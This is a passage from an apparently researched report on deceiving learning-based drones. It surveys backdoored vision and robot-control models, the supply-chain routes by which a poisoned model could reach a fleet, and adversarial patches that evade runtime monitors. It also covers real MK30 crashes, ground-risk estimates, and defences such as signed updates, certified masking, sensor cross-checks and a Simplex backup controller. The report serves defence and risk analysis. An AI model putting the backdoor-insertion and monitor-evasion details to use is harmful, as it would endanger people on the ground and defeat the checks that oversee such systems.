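The trigger's position in the image probably explains much of the gap. In the simulator, moving the trigger from its usual place to the centre cut one backdoored model's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%. On the real arm, the trigger object shifted across the image as the arm moved. A drone's view changes even more, so a backdoor planted this way could easily fail in flight. If it worked, the closest equivalent for a parcel drone would be releasing the parcel early.

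However, the 20% is not a general limit for real robots. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) reports up to ten successes in ten triggered trials on a real arm, after researchers altered five of the 50 training demonstrations. The triggers were common workshop objects, and the arm still completed up to ten out of ten trials without them.

*BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used a knife and a vase as triggers for backdoors in simulated household robots. Once the trigger object came into view, the robot dropped its task and pursued the attacker's goal, which took nine steps on average. A similar backdoor in a drone could change the rest of its mission after a brief sighting of the trigger.

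The best attack success rate was 80.8%, and the fully trained models never reacted when the trigger object was absent. Without a second training stage to help it distinguish scenes with the object from those without, one model reacted wrongly in 81.3% of ordinary scenes, so a poorly trained backdoor can be easy to notice. The successful models completed only 18% to 34% of their ordinary tasks. Zhan and colleagues correctly note that this matches or beats the same models trained without the backdoor, but nobody would use such an unreliable drone for real work.

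Of these experiments, only the landing-pad study used pictures taken from an aircraft. A survey, *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), mentions one other backdoor involving drones. It roughly halved the performance of the policy a group of drones used to hand computing work to other machines. That could slow the group's decisions, which is a different problem from misjudging a landing pad. The floor patch is better evidence of what a trigger can do to a moving vehicle, though it was tested on a wheeled one.

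### How an altered model could reach a fleet

An attacker has several points at which to alter a model, and most are far from the drone.

An attacker's earliest chance to plant a trigger is in a public dataset. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) shows that a small number of poisoned demonstrations can make a robot arm move to a fixed position whenever a certain word appears in its instructions. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) poisons 1% of the data and notes that four quite different vision-language-action models share this exposure because they all learn from demonstrations. A company that collects its own pictures, as Zipline does for its delivery sites, is safer from this kind of attack.

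Even that company may start from someone else's weights, because training a vision model from scratch is expensive. Ahmari and colleagues, for example, built their landing model on public weights trained on general photographs. In Zhan and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publishes an altered model on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, and developers download it because it scores well on standard tasks. They also planted a weaker backdoor in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a closed model can carry one too if the developer gets the customised version from an untrustworthy contractor.

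Triggers can also come from suppliers. *PNAct* (2025) considers a user who outsources the training of a policy or downloads a trained one. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) considers an attack by the maker of the simulator used to train a policy. In its demonstration, an agent at a junction begins to stop for another agent, then drives on and crashes when the trigger appears. Drone developers use simulators heavily because simulated crashes damage nothing, and they may check the simulator less carefully than their data.

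An attacker can also replace the finished model on its way to the aircraft. That could happen on the manufacturer's update server, during maintenance or through a ground station. Rout and Kumar describe the ground station as a computer with its own operating system and software, which plans missions and exchanges data with the flight controller. This makes it open to ordinary computer attacks. If the operator also uses it to install software on the aircraft, an attacker who controls it could install an altered model.

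An attack can also spread from an infected drone to its ground station or to other drones, which already trust the drone to some extent. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks on this kind of attack. The talk covers weaknesses in MAVLink, a protocol that the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot use to communicate. An altered model could plausibly spread the same way, although the talk isn't about trained models.

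These attacks are possibilities, and it is hard to find a public case of a commercial drone fleet flying with a backdoored model. That is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor causes no incidents until it is triggered.

### Why one model gives every drone the same fault

If each drone in a depot of 24 had an independent 1% chance of carrying a fault, about one such depot in five would have at least one faulty drone, and hardly any would have more than two. If all 24 drones run the same model, and that model has a 1% chance of carrying a backdoor, then 99 depots in 100 have no faulty drones and one has 24. The average number of faulty drones is the same in both cases, but in the second a single trigger works on the whole fleet.

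Redundancy within one drone fails for the same reason. Two computers running copies of the same model will both misread the marked pad, so comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Releasing an update to a few drones first helps catch ordinary bugs, but those drones will fly normally unless someone happens to show them the trigger.

The problem can extend beyond one company. Petrovsky, in *Attack on the Drones*, observed that flight controllers differ little from maker to maker, giving attackers a "homogenous surface". Similarly, if several companies build their perception models from the same pretrained weights, a backdoor in those weights could affect each company's drones, provided it survives that company's further training.

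A trigger affects only the drones that see it, so a mark in one garden affects only the drones that deliver there, while a mark beside a busy depot could affect most of the fleet. A shared model is easier to fix, because the manufacturer can replace it everywhere with one update. Running different models on different drones would limit the damage, but the manufacturer would have to test and maintain each one.

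### Finding a backdoor and removing it

Inspecting the training data works best when the attacker has altered many examples. A reviewer would probably notice 900 landing pads with the same pattern, but could easily miss one or two altered demonstrations among 432. Xu and colleagues suggest using software to filter out rare or near-duplicate demonstrations in which a safety-critical action happens at a critical moment. For a drone, such a filter might also discard genuine emergency manoeuvres, which are rare and important. A company that downloads a trained model's weights usually has no training data to inspect.

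It can still test the model. Xu and colleagues propose adding marks, shifts and lighting changes to pictures around critical moments and measuring how often the dangerous action follows. This finds only triggers that resemble the ones the testers try. Other tools search automatically for a small pattern that pushes many different pictures towards the same answer. They suit backdoors with one fixed answer, but are less suited to those that make the model erratic, as in *BadVLA*, or that are triggered by a sequence of events.

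Examining the main model may also miss a fault in software that runs beside it. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a small second network that runs beside a wheeled robot's learned controller and multiplies the controller's output. The second network changes nothing in normal driving, and the controller itself contains no trojan. Delivery drones rarely use learned controllers, but a supplier could hide extra software beside a perception model in the same way.

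A backdoor can survive further training on clean data. When *BadVLA* retrained its backdoored models on new tasks, ordinary performance recovered, but the attack still scored between 71% and 100%. It also scored above 96% on average after JPEG compression, which had worked well against computed noise, and adding noise to the images didn't stop it either. The researchers designed this backdoor with full control over the training, so a cruder one might be easier to remove.

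The surest remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from clean weights and data, but this is expensive and requires knowing which weights and data are clean.

### Signed updates and provenance records

A digital signature lets a drone verify that an update came from the manufacturer and that nobody has changed it since. The *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation, recommends signing both firmware and configuration updates. It also recommends measured boot, in which the drone records what software it loads at each stage so that a fleet manager can check it remotely. Both measures help against hidden triggers only if they cover the model's weights as well as the flight software.

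Signature checks would stop someone from swapping the model on its way to the drone, or at least reveal the swap, but they don't protect against a model that was already backdoored when the manufacturer signed it. In that case, every drone verifies the signature, accepts the update and reports that it is running approved software.

A signature check at startup can also miss later changes to the model. *FlipVLA* (2026) plants a backdoor in a vision-language-action model by flipping bits in its weights, without poisoned data. If an attacker could do this in the drone's memory after startup, the stored file would still match its signature. Repeating the check during flight would help but would take some computing time.

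OWASP also advises rollback protection, which prevents a drone from installing an older, more vulnerable version. If someone finds a backdoor, the last clean model may be an older version that this protection would block. The manufacturer would then have to sign that model again as a new release, and should have a procedure for doing so ready in advance.

Provenance records cover the period before a model is signed. They list the datasets, starting weights, simulator and contractors used for each model, and the drones that received it. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the manufacturer can identify the affected drones within hours. US limits on foreign components focus on the supplier's nationality, which is less useful for this purpose because a poisoned file can come from an anonymous account anywhere.

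But an accurate record can still describe a poisoned model. It lists where a dataset came from, and somebody still has to judge whether to trust that source. Records also tend to go back no further than the supplier's own, and large public datasets often contain pictures from thousands of contributors whom nobody has checked.

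## What a deceived drone can do to people and infrastructure

A poisoned model, a false satellite signal and a misleading sign can all cause the same kind of crash. Accidental crashes are the best guide to what these crashes look like, because a software bug or an unmapped crane can produce the same wrong output as a deception. Many of the best-documented recent accidents involve Amazon's MK30, a six-propeller delivery drone.

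### Delivery drones that misjudged their surroundings

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones switched off their motors in mid-air at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was at 217 feet (66 metres), and the second, four minutes later, was at 183 feet. False lidar readings had led the software to register the drones as landed and cut the power, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on investigators' documents.

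The false altitude reading is well established, but accounts conflict on whether rain helped trigger it. Bloomberg reported that a software update had made the sensors easier to confuse in rain. However, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found in its final report that there was no rain in the area that day. The probable cause reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of rain.

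Amazon's previous model had two metal switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground, and its software registered a landing only if two of three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Bloomberg's sources thought the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the switches.

NTSB's *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) describes another crash at Pendleton, during a test in which staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. It came to a stop on the ground, then unexpectedly rose, began to oscillate and crashed. The other drone was real, but a ghost aircraft or a false obstacle could set off the same sequence.

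Amazon's drones have also crashed during customer deliveries. In November 2025, one clipped an internet cable while climbing from a garden in Waco, Texas, and made an automatic emergency landing. On 20 November 2026, another delivered shampoo to a garden in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. As it climbed away, it hit a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on the neighbour's garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. Nobody was hurt. The two accidents suggest that thin cables were still a problem for the MK30.

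In February 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and fell to the ground. FOX Business' *Amazon Prime Air drone crashes into Texas apartment building* reports that a resident who filmed it described sparks and a burning smell to a local station. The fire department found no fire and minimal damage, according to Ryan in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*. Amazon said it was investigating the cause.

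A delivery can also go wrong without a crash. *Amazon Delivery Drone Drops Package Directly Into Customer's Swimming Pool* (Landymore, 2026) describes a parcel that landed in the middle of the pool. A lost parcel usually costs the company a refund, but Amazon's drones also carry medicine, which can be harder to replace in time.

### Cranes, scaffolding and the workers below

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane on a job site in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial copy of the investigators' records, the company's ground crew had scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 and found no obstructions. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan wasn't due until about midday. The first drone hit the boom at 9:49.

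The drones were flying a route planned at about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet. The operator put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet. The records don't resolve this difference or give a probable cause.

Amazon said it was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones", according to AvBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. This makes sense only if Amazon's system relied on people to spot new cranes, because the drones' own sensors did not prevent the collision. If a drone depends on a morning scan for cranes, an attacker could use a false position to bring it to a crane even if the scan had recorded that crane correctly.

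The crane had no structural damage, only paint from the drone. The operator still had to stop work, lower the boom and inspect it. The outcome could have been worse if the crane had been lifting a load over people, or if the wreckage had hit someone.

Inspection drones fly closer to people. A worker on scaffolding may be level with the drone and have no room to step back, and even a light impact could cause a fall. Falling parts could hit people on the ground. A 6-kilogram inspection drone that drops 30 metres can hit with up to 1,770 joules of energy, and a hard hat doesn't cover the shoulders or neck. These scenarios are hypothetical, as the Arizona crash involved a delivery drone passing over the site.

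### Lost surveillance and captured drones

A security drone can fail without hitting anything. If its tracker follows an intruder's accomplice, or a false obstacle stops it short of the fence, the site loses its view from above. If the drone flies for 30 minutes and takes 45 minutes to recharge, a deception that wastes one flight leaves the site without that view for 75 minutes, unless the dock holds a second drone. Fixed cameras and guards limit the damage, so a site that has replaced its guards with a drone is more vulnerable.

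If a drone lands in the wrong place, someone else may also take it. Its stored video could reveal patrol times and blind spots, and its memory might contain login details for the operator's servers. During the interference in Tbilisi, one news outlet's drone disappeared and its owner never found it.

Shrestha and colleagues note that a drone's emergency procedures may include deleting sensitive flight data. This protects the operator but can destroy the evidence of an attack. Encrypting the data avoids the problem, as long as the drone doesn't store the key in readable form.

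### How hard a drone hits

The energy of an impact depends on the drone's mass m and speed v:

E = ½ × m × v²

The table compares an MK30 with a camera drone weighing 0.25 kilograms, about the same as the Mini 4 Pro in the umbrella tests. The MK30 weighs 80 pounds (36 kilograms), according to AvBrief. FLYING reports that it cruises at up to 73 miles an hour and delivers from a height of about 13 feet (4 metres).

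| What hits | Mass | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera drone, approaching the umbrella | 0.25 kg | 5.6 m/s | 4 J |
| Camera drone, falling (assumed speed) | 0.25 kg | 15 m/s | 28 J |
| MK30's heaviest parcel, dropped from delivery height | 2.3 kg | 8.8 m/s | 88 J |
| MK30, falling from delivery height | 36 kg | 8.8 m/s | 1,400 J |
| MK30, at top cruising speed | 36 kg | 33 m/s | 19,000 J |

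The MK30 at cruising speed has almost 700 times the energy of the falling camera drone. In the December crashes, a fall from 217 feet would have given it 23,500 joules, minus what it lost to air resistance.

Translating joules into injuries is harder. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022) cites one study that assumed certain death above 80 joules and another that set the threshold at 92. The parcel's 88 joules fall between the two, so under the first assumption, a parcel from an ordinary delivery would kill anyone it hit. *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022) cites a third study that used a flat 17% chance of death. These assumptions simplify calculations, but they differ too much to predict what would happen to a particular person.

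The best physical evidence comes from ASSURE, a group of universities that studies drones for the FAA. In the first phase, Arterburn, Ewing and colleagues (2016) argued in *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation* that the usual military thresholds, which came from work on metal debris from missiles, were too strict for small drones. A plastic drone bends and breaks, and it touches a larger area of the body, so less of its energy causes injury.

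The second phase tested drone impacts on human cadavers. Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues (2021), in *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019*, found a skeletal injury in only one of 33 high-speed impacts. They warn that concussion may be common in higher-energy collisions. Nobody had validated a way to predict concussion from drone impacts, and cadavers can't show its symptoms.

This is reassuring about camera drones, but it doesn't apply to an MK30. The drones and other objects in the second phase weighed between 0.75 and 13.2 pounds, and an MK30 is six times as heavy as the heaviest of them. Even if nine-tenths of the MK30's kinetic energy at cruising speed went into breaking the drone itself, 1,900 joules would remain.

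People in cars have more protection. *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023) estimates that the chance of direct, serious harm to them is very low. This estimate excludes indirect harm, such as a driver swerving after something hits the windscreen.

### Rotor cuts and battery fires

A spinning propeller can cut someone even when the aircraft is barely moving. The first ASSURE study identified rotor diameter as the most important design feature for these injuries, and the team tested propellers on artificial skin with and without blade guards. Mississippi State University, an ASSURE member, summarised the conclusion as "blade guards required for flight over people".

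Amazon's previous drone could land in a garden and had enclosed propellers to protect people and pets. Claims Journal reports that the MK30's propellers are more exposed because it drops parcels from about 13 feet instead of landing. That distance protects the customer only while the drone measures its height correctly and has no reason to land. An attack that causes an emergency landing removes this protection. The lightweight drones that crashed in 60% and 80% of the umbrella tests carry little energy, but their propellers could still injure an eye.

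A drone's battery can catch fire after a crash, even if the impact hurts nobody. In Arizona, a battery broke out of the wreckage and caught fire. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that one person was examined for smoke inhalation. An earlier Amazon test crash, at Pendleton in 2021, set a field on fire.

The first ASSURE study found that makers of small drones rarely mark their batteries as compliant with safety standards. Many of the standard tests also involve forces unlike those of a drone hitting the ground. The researchers called for more work on the fire risk, which energy calculations like the ones above leave out. A light drone could do more damage by catching fire on a dry roof than by hitting it.

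### The usual estimate of ground risk

Risk studies usually multiply the chance of a crash by the chance that it hits someone and the chance that the person is badly hurt. *A Novel Multi-Layer Framework for BVLoS Drone Operation* (2023) does this for each cell of a map, using the probability of death as the last factor. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) instead counts the people a falling drone would hit, and allows for the shelter that buildings and trees provide. For serious injuries, the estimate looks like this:

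injuries per flight hour = crash rate × people in the impact area × share without shelter × chance of serious injury

Take a heavy delivery drone over a suburb, with these invented but plausible values:

- It crashes once in 10,000 flight hours.
- A crash affects 10 square metres, and 2,000 people live in each square kilometre, which puts 0.02 people in the impact area on average.
- One person in ten is outdoors and unprotected.
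- Someone it hits has a 50% chance of serious injury.

The result is 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one serious injury per 10 million flight hours. According to Mint, Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day. If each flight takes 15 minutes, that is about 550,000 hours a year, or an estimated one serious injury every 18 years.

The crash rate is the easiest of these values to check. Amazon reported "hundreds of thousands" of deliveries in 2026. If that means 400,000, the drones flew for about 100,000 hours, and the crashes in Richardson and Huntington Woods alone give a rate of one crash per 50,000 hours. Less publicized crashes would raise the rate, so one per 10,000 hours is cautious but not unreasonable.

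### What changes when someone chooses the time and place

The estimate assumes that a crash is equally likely at any point of the flight, so the people below are a representative sample of the population. But an attacker can wait until the drone is near a crowd. In a busy square with one person for every 5 square metres, two people are in the impact area, both unsheltered. With the same 50% chance of serious injury, a crash causes one serious injury on average, compared with 0.001 for a random crash over the suburb. The higher density of people makes the average 100 times higher, and the lack of shelter multiplies it by another 10.

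The attack may fail. If one attempt in ten brings the drone down on the crowd, each attempt causes 0.1 serious injuries on average. A single attempt a year would then nearly triple the fleet's expected serious injuries, from about 0.055 to 0.155 a year. One in ten is probably too high, because most attacks demonstrated by researchers can stop or divert a drone but can't bring it down within a few metres of a target. A drone that makes a controlled emergency landing may also steer away from people.

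More detailed population data only partly solves the problem. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* lets the number of people vary with time and place, so it can distinguish a business district at noon from the same streets at night. This can help an operator route drones around a crowd. But if the calculation treats the moment of the crash as random, it underestimates the risk from an attacker who chooses that moment.

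Attackers also change the chance of several crashes at once. At one crash in 10,000 hours, a quarter-hour flight has a 1 in 40,000 chance of crashing. If crashes were independent, the chance that two particular flights both crashed would be 1 in 1.6 billion. Yet two MK30s crashed minutes apart at Pendleton in December 2024 because of a shared software fault, and two more did so in Arizona less than ten months later because they shared a route and an out-of-date scan. The pilots' association AOPA, quoted in FLYING, took the Arizona crashes as a sign of "a systemic problem".

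An attacker can disrupt many drones with a single attack, for example by jamming satellite signals around a depot or exploiting a model that the whole fleet shares. A few remote pilots could then face many crashes in one afternoon.

Stopping the remaining flights quickly would limit the damage, but the Arizona case shows how hard this can be. According to its record in NTSB Reports (2025), the second drone left Amazon's delivery centre about seven minutes after the first one's flight data stopped. Before stopping flights, someone has to notice that a drone is missing and suspect a cause that could affect the next one. An attacker could also make the first crash look like an ordinary fault.

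### Power lines and substations

The Michigan crash interrupted a power supply on a very small scale. The drone became entangled in the line that feeds a house, and the utility had to cut the power briefly to remove it, according to CBS News' *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*. The utility then restored service in full.

A drone that fell across a larger power line could cause a short circuit and cut power to a neighbourhood. Protective equipment would normally disconnect the line within a fraction of a second, which limits damage to the grid but causes the outage. The line may have to stay off until a crew removes the wreckage. A substation connects many lines, so a fault there could affect more customers. Parcel routes can avoid substations, but drones that inspect electrical equipment have to fly close to it, where a small error in position could cause a collision.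 These outcomes are hypothetical, and none of the Amazon crashes described here caused one.

### Airports and emergency services

The software that keeps many drones away from airports relies on each drone's estimate of its position. If that estimate is false, a drone can enter the airspace around an airport while the software places it outside. An airport may suspend flights after a sighting, so the drone could cause disruption without hitting an airliner.

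Interference has already stopped one emergency service, the lifeguards in Palanga, from using its drone. Firefighters had to respond to the crashes in Arizona and Richardson. Several crashes at once could keep crews from other emergencies.

A collision with an air ambulance or police helicopter would be far more serious. These helicopters fly low and land in places that route planners cannot predict. A delivery drone misled about its own position might not give way in time.

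### Confirmed attacks outside the laboratory

No confirmed attack on a civilian drone's learned components appears in the accident records described above or in the real-world cases that Shrestha and colleagues list. Outside research, the attacks with the best evidence affected satellite navigation, as in Lithuania and Georgia.

The cases Shrestha and colleagues describe are military, and none involved deceiving a trained model. In 2012, an S-100 drone crashed into its control vehicle during a test flight in South Korea, killing one person and injuring two. The South Korean military was reportedly investigating whether North Korean interference with GPS caused the crash. The survey also describes attackers capturing a US RQ-170 by jamming its GPS and supplying false signals, but this account came from the Iranian side and the US has not confirmed it. In the third case, a virus recorded pilots'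 keystrokes at a US drone base in 2011.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Investigators don't examine every crash. The NTSB classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and left it to the FAA, and it had not decided whether to investigate the Michigan crash when Mint published its report. A successful deception could also look like an ordinary accident. If someone had used a false obstacle to push a drone into the cart at Pendleton, the NTSB's finding of "failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle" would still have been accurate. To identify the attack, investigators would need the camera images and raw sensor readings from the seconds before the crash, and a reason to look for deception.

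## Checks on board that detect or contain a deception

Software on a drone has only seconds to react to a deception. Five kinds of defence can act before a false input affects the motors: an input filter, a more robust model, a comparison with another sensor, a runtime monitor that checks behaviour over time, and a simple backup controller that can override the learned controller. The defences later in this list generally depend less on knowing what the attack looks like.

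### Filtering the input

An image filter blurs or blanks regions that seem artificial before the model uses the image. A region may seem artificial because, for example, it has an unusual texture or too much influence on the model's answer. Such filters tend to fail on patterns that their designers didn't anticipate. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) calls this security "shallow" because the defences cannot handle unfamiliar patches or image noise. A filter could also blank out a child's patterned raincoat and so hide the child from a drone that needs to avoid them.

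Simpler filters compress, blur or resize every image. Xie and colleagues consider these ineffective against printed patterns, because attackers already design the patterns to survive changes in distance, angle and light. Lens hoods, a physical filter, can't block a lamp that is in view.

### Models with a mathematical guarantee

Adversarial training adds attacked images with correct labels to the training data. *IPG* (2025) warns that the model may then resist only the patches it was trained on, because these patches tend to appear in particular places and shapes.

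A certified defence proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's output for a given image, whatever the patch shows and wherever it is. The usual method makes many copies of the image and covers a different part of each with a blank square, called a mask. If a mask hides the whole patch, the model's output for that copy depends only on genuine pixels. The defence must then determine which outputs to trust.

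Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, calculated how many masks this takes. A mask of width M hides a whole patch of width w only if the patch's centre falls within a strip of width M − w. For an image of width L:

masks per side = L / (M − w), rounded up

The researchers' images were 224 pixels wide, and a patch covering 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. With 48-pixel masks, the formula gives 14 masks per side, or 196 in total. They covered every position six times, which takes 1,176 masks. The model has to run once for each mask, so a camera recording 30 frames a second would require more than 35,000 runs a second.

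With a patch covering 2% of the image, the best version of CertMask certified 75.5% of test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. PatchCleanser, the leading earlier method, certified 62.1%. PatchCleanser masks each image in two rounds, so the number of times it runs the classifier can grow with the square of the number of masks.

The higher figure calls for some caution because CertMask's voting rule seems to have a gap. When the answers differ, the rule accepts one that appears exactly six times, since six masks hide the whole patch. If no answer appears exactly six times, it chooses the majority answer. But a mask that hides only most of the patch may also restore the correct answer, which would then appear more than six times. The rule would choose the majority answer, which could be the attacker's. PatchCleanser checks minority answers in a second round, so its 62.1%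 may be more reliable.

Guarantees for object detection have been harder to obtain. According to *ObjectSeeker* (2022), the only earlier certified defence against patches that hide objects covered about 30% of objects in one standard collection and 10% in another, even when the patch was small and far from the object. ObjectSeeker runs a detector on masked copies of the image and keeps the boxes that the detector missed in the original, without needing to know the patch's size. It might help a parcel drone detect a person below it. An extra box would only delay the delivery, but the method does not stop attacks that make the detector report false obstacles.

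Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, survey guarantees for classification, detection and segmentation, which labels every pixel. Extending them to the trackers in following drones is difficult for several reasons:

- A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its answers for different masked copies are easy to compare. A tracker's box can have any position and size.
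- The FlyTrap umbrella hides the person, so a mask over the umbrella leaves little for the tracker to find.
- The umbrella is too big. In the earlier example, a 1.2-metre umbrella 12 metres away is 100 pixels across. If the tracker searches an area 300 pixels square, the umbrella fills almost 9% of it, and more as the drone approaches.
- Each box determines where the tracker searches next, so one error can spoil later frames. If each frame independently had a 75.5% chance of certification, the chance of certifying 30 in a row would be about 1 in 4,600. Consecutive frames are similar, so the real chance would be higher, but a guarantee for single images still says little about a whole flight.

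### Comparing one sensor with another

A second sensor is most useful if an attack on the first doesn't also affect it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in learned components, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this problem. For example, a bright light can mislead two identical cameras but won't change a barometer's reading.

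| Suspicious reading | Possible cross-check | When the check may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tracking box shrinks | A rangefinder or depth camera | Light also misleads the depth sensor |
| The satellite position drifts | Camera images matched to a stored map | The ground is featureless or has changed |
| The gyroscope reports a turn | Movement in the camera image, or a different gyroscope | The view is dark, or both sensors share a corrupted data line |
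| An obstacle appears | A different type of range sensor | The sensor cannot detect thin or distant objects |

Software that compares two measurements can detect a disagreement but may be unable to identify the wrong reading, while a third measurement lets it outvote one false reading. Ghazanfari and colleagues list sensor voting among the defences for air taxis, along with checks that camera and lidar measurements of the scene's shape match. Small drones have less room for a third sensor.

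Feeding every sensor into one learned model is a weaker defence than a separate rule that compares two distances, and it is harder to test. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fragility of models that combine several types of sensor data as an overlooked problem.

### Three monitors tested against FlyTrap

A runtime monitor can also check whether a sequence of outputs makes sense. Xie and colleagues tested three such monitors against FlyTrap, using recorded video for two and a simulator for the third.

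PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement fits the class the detector assigned to it. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a network to classify objects using only the sequence of bounding boxes the detector draws around them. A person's box, for example, is usually taller and thinner than a car's and moves differently. PercepGuard raises an alarm if the network's classification differs from the detector's. In the team's own tests on road scenes, the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. PercepGuard caught up to 99% of ordinary patch attacks and 85.6% of those designed to evade it.

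*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) uses software to find a person's head, torso and limbs, then checks whether these match the tracked box and move consistently over time. Its reported average detection rate was 96.78%, with 3.29% false alarms.

Both monitors did worse against FlyTrap. The table shows average alarm rates across four trackers. Xie and colleagues designed the "adapted" patterns to evade the monitor.

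| What the camera saw | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| A person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| An ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| A plain FlyTrap pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| An adapted FlyTrap pattern | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard almost stopped working against the adapted patterns. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often for an ordinary umbrella, so an operator would learn very little from a VOGUES alarm about someone with an umbrella. Evading the monitors lowered the attack's digital score by at most about 10 percentage points, and on one tracker the score rose.

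These tests don't cover the strongest version of PercepGuard, because Xie and colleagues used only the boxes. Man and colleagues raised its detection rate against evasive attacks from 85.6% to 99% in simulation by adding the vehicle's speed and its speed relative to the object. Xie and colleagues also had to adapt VOGUES to follow a single object and retrain a part that its developers hadn't released.

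Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed the third monitor, *VisionGuard*, for road vehicles. In the FlyTrap test, it predicted the drone's motion from its recent motion and looked for a mismatch. It missed the attack at every alarm threshold tested, including some at which normal tracking set off an alarm. The test was a small simulation of one attack sequence, about 13 seconds long, with movement along a single line. The result is still plausible because a drone that approaches a shrunken box can fly quite smoothly.

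All three monitors check whether the output is plausible, so an attacker who knows the check can aim for a plausible but wrong output. A slow satellite drift passes the Kalman filter's consistency test for the same reason. A better monitor needs information that the attacker can't easily control, such as an independent distance measurement.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a delivery company makes 10,000 ten-minute flights a day, and its monitor has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per minute:

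10,000 flights × 10 minutes × 0.001 = 100 false alarms a day

The monitor would raise a false alarm on one flight in a hundred. If someone attacked the fleet once a month and the monitor caught 90% of attacks, only about one alarm in 3,300 would be genuine.

The monitors in the FlyTrap tests are much further from practical use than this example. If PercepGuard judged every ten frames of a 30-frame-a-second video, it would make 180 judgements a minute. With a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per judgement, it would raise more than one false alarm a minute. Some would occur close together and count as one event, but there would still be too many to land the drone each time.

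Requiring two monitors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any minute, both would raise one in the same minute about once every ten days across the fleet. But low sun could confuse two camera-based monitors at once, so the real improvement might be much smaller. A clever attack may also trigger only one monitor and so go undetected.

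The drone's response should therefore start with a minor, reversible step, such as stopping its approach, holding its height and comparing the suspect reading with another sensor for a second or two. If the readings agree, the drone continues. Otherwise, it stops using the suspect component, alerts a pilot and chooses a fallback that doesn't depend on that component. If the second check cleared 95 of the 100 false alarms, the company would lose five flights a day. Landing after every alarm would put 100 drones a day on streets and in gardens, which could easily cause more harm than the attacks.

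Some alarms leave no time for this. A drone two metres from a person should stop at once, and an unnecessary stop there does very little harm.

### A backup controller that can override the learned one

Runtime assurance limits what a learned component can do, whether or not anyone has detected an attack. The best-known design is Simplex, which engineers first developed to test new controllers safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its parts as a capable but unverified controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them.

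The safe controller can have a simpler job than the learned controller. On a drone that follows a target, it only has to stop the drone, so engineers can test or verify it far more thoroughly than an object tracker. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller outputs a proposed movement, and the monitor allows or blocks it.

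For a following drone, engineers could build this in four steps.

1. **Define a safe region.** They choose how close the drone may come to a person, say 3 metres. The safe region contains every combination of distance and speed from which the drone can still stop outside that limit.
2. **Measure the distance independently.** A rangefinder supplies the distance D to the nearest surface. The tracking box plays no part.
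3. **Set a switching rule.** If v is the speed towards the surface, t the delay before braking starts, a the braking rate and m the safety margin, the backup takes over when:

   D ≤ v × t + v² / (2 × a) + m

4. **Define the fallback.** The backup controller brakes and hovers. It returns control only when the drone is well outside the switching distance, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating.

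At the 5.6 metres a second from the Mini 4 Pro's screen recording, a drone with an assumed delay of 0.3 seconds and an assumed braking rate of 4 metres per second squared would travel 1.7 metres before it starts braking and 3.9 metres while it brakes. With the 3-metre limit and half a metre for sensor error added, the backup would take over at about 9.1 metres, whether an umbrella, a written sign or a hidden trigger had caused the approach.

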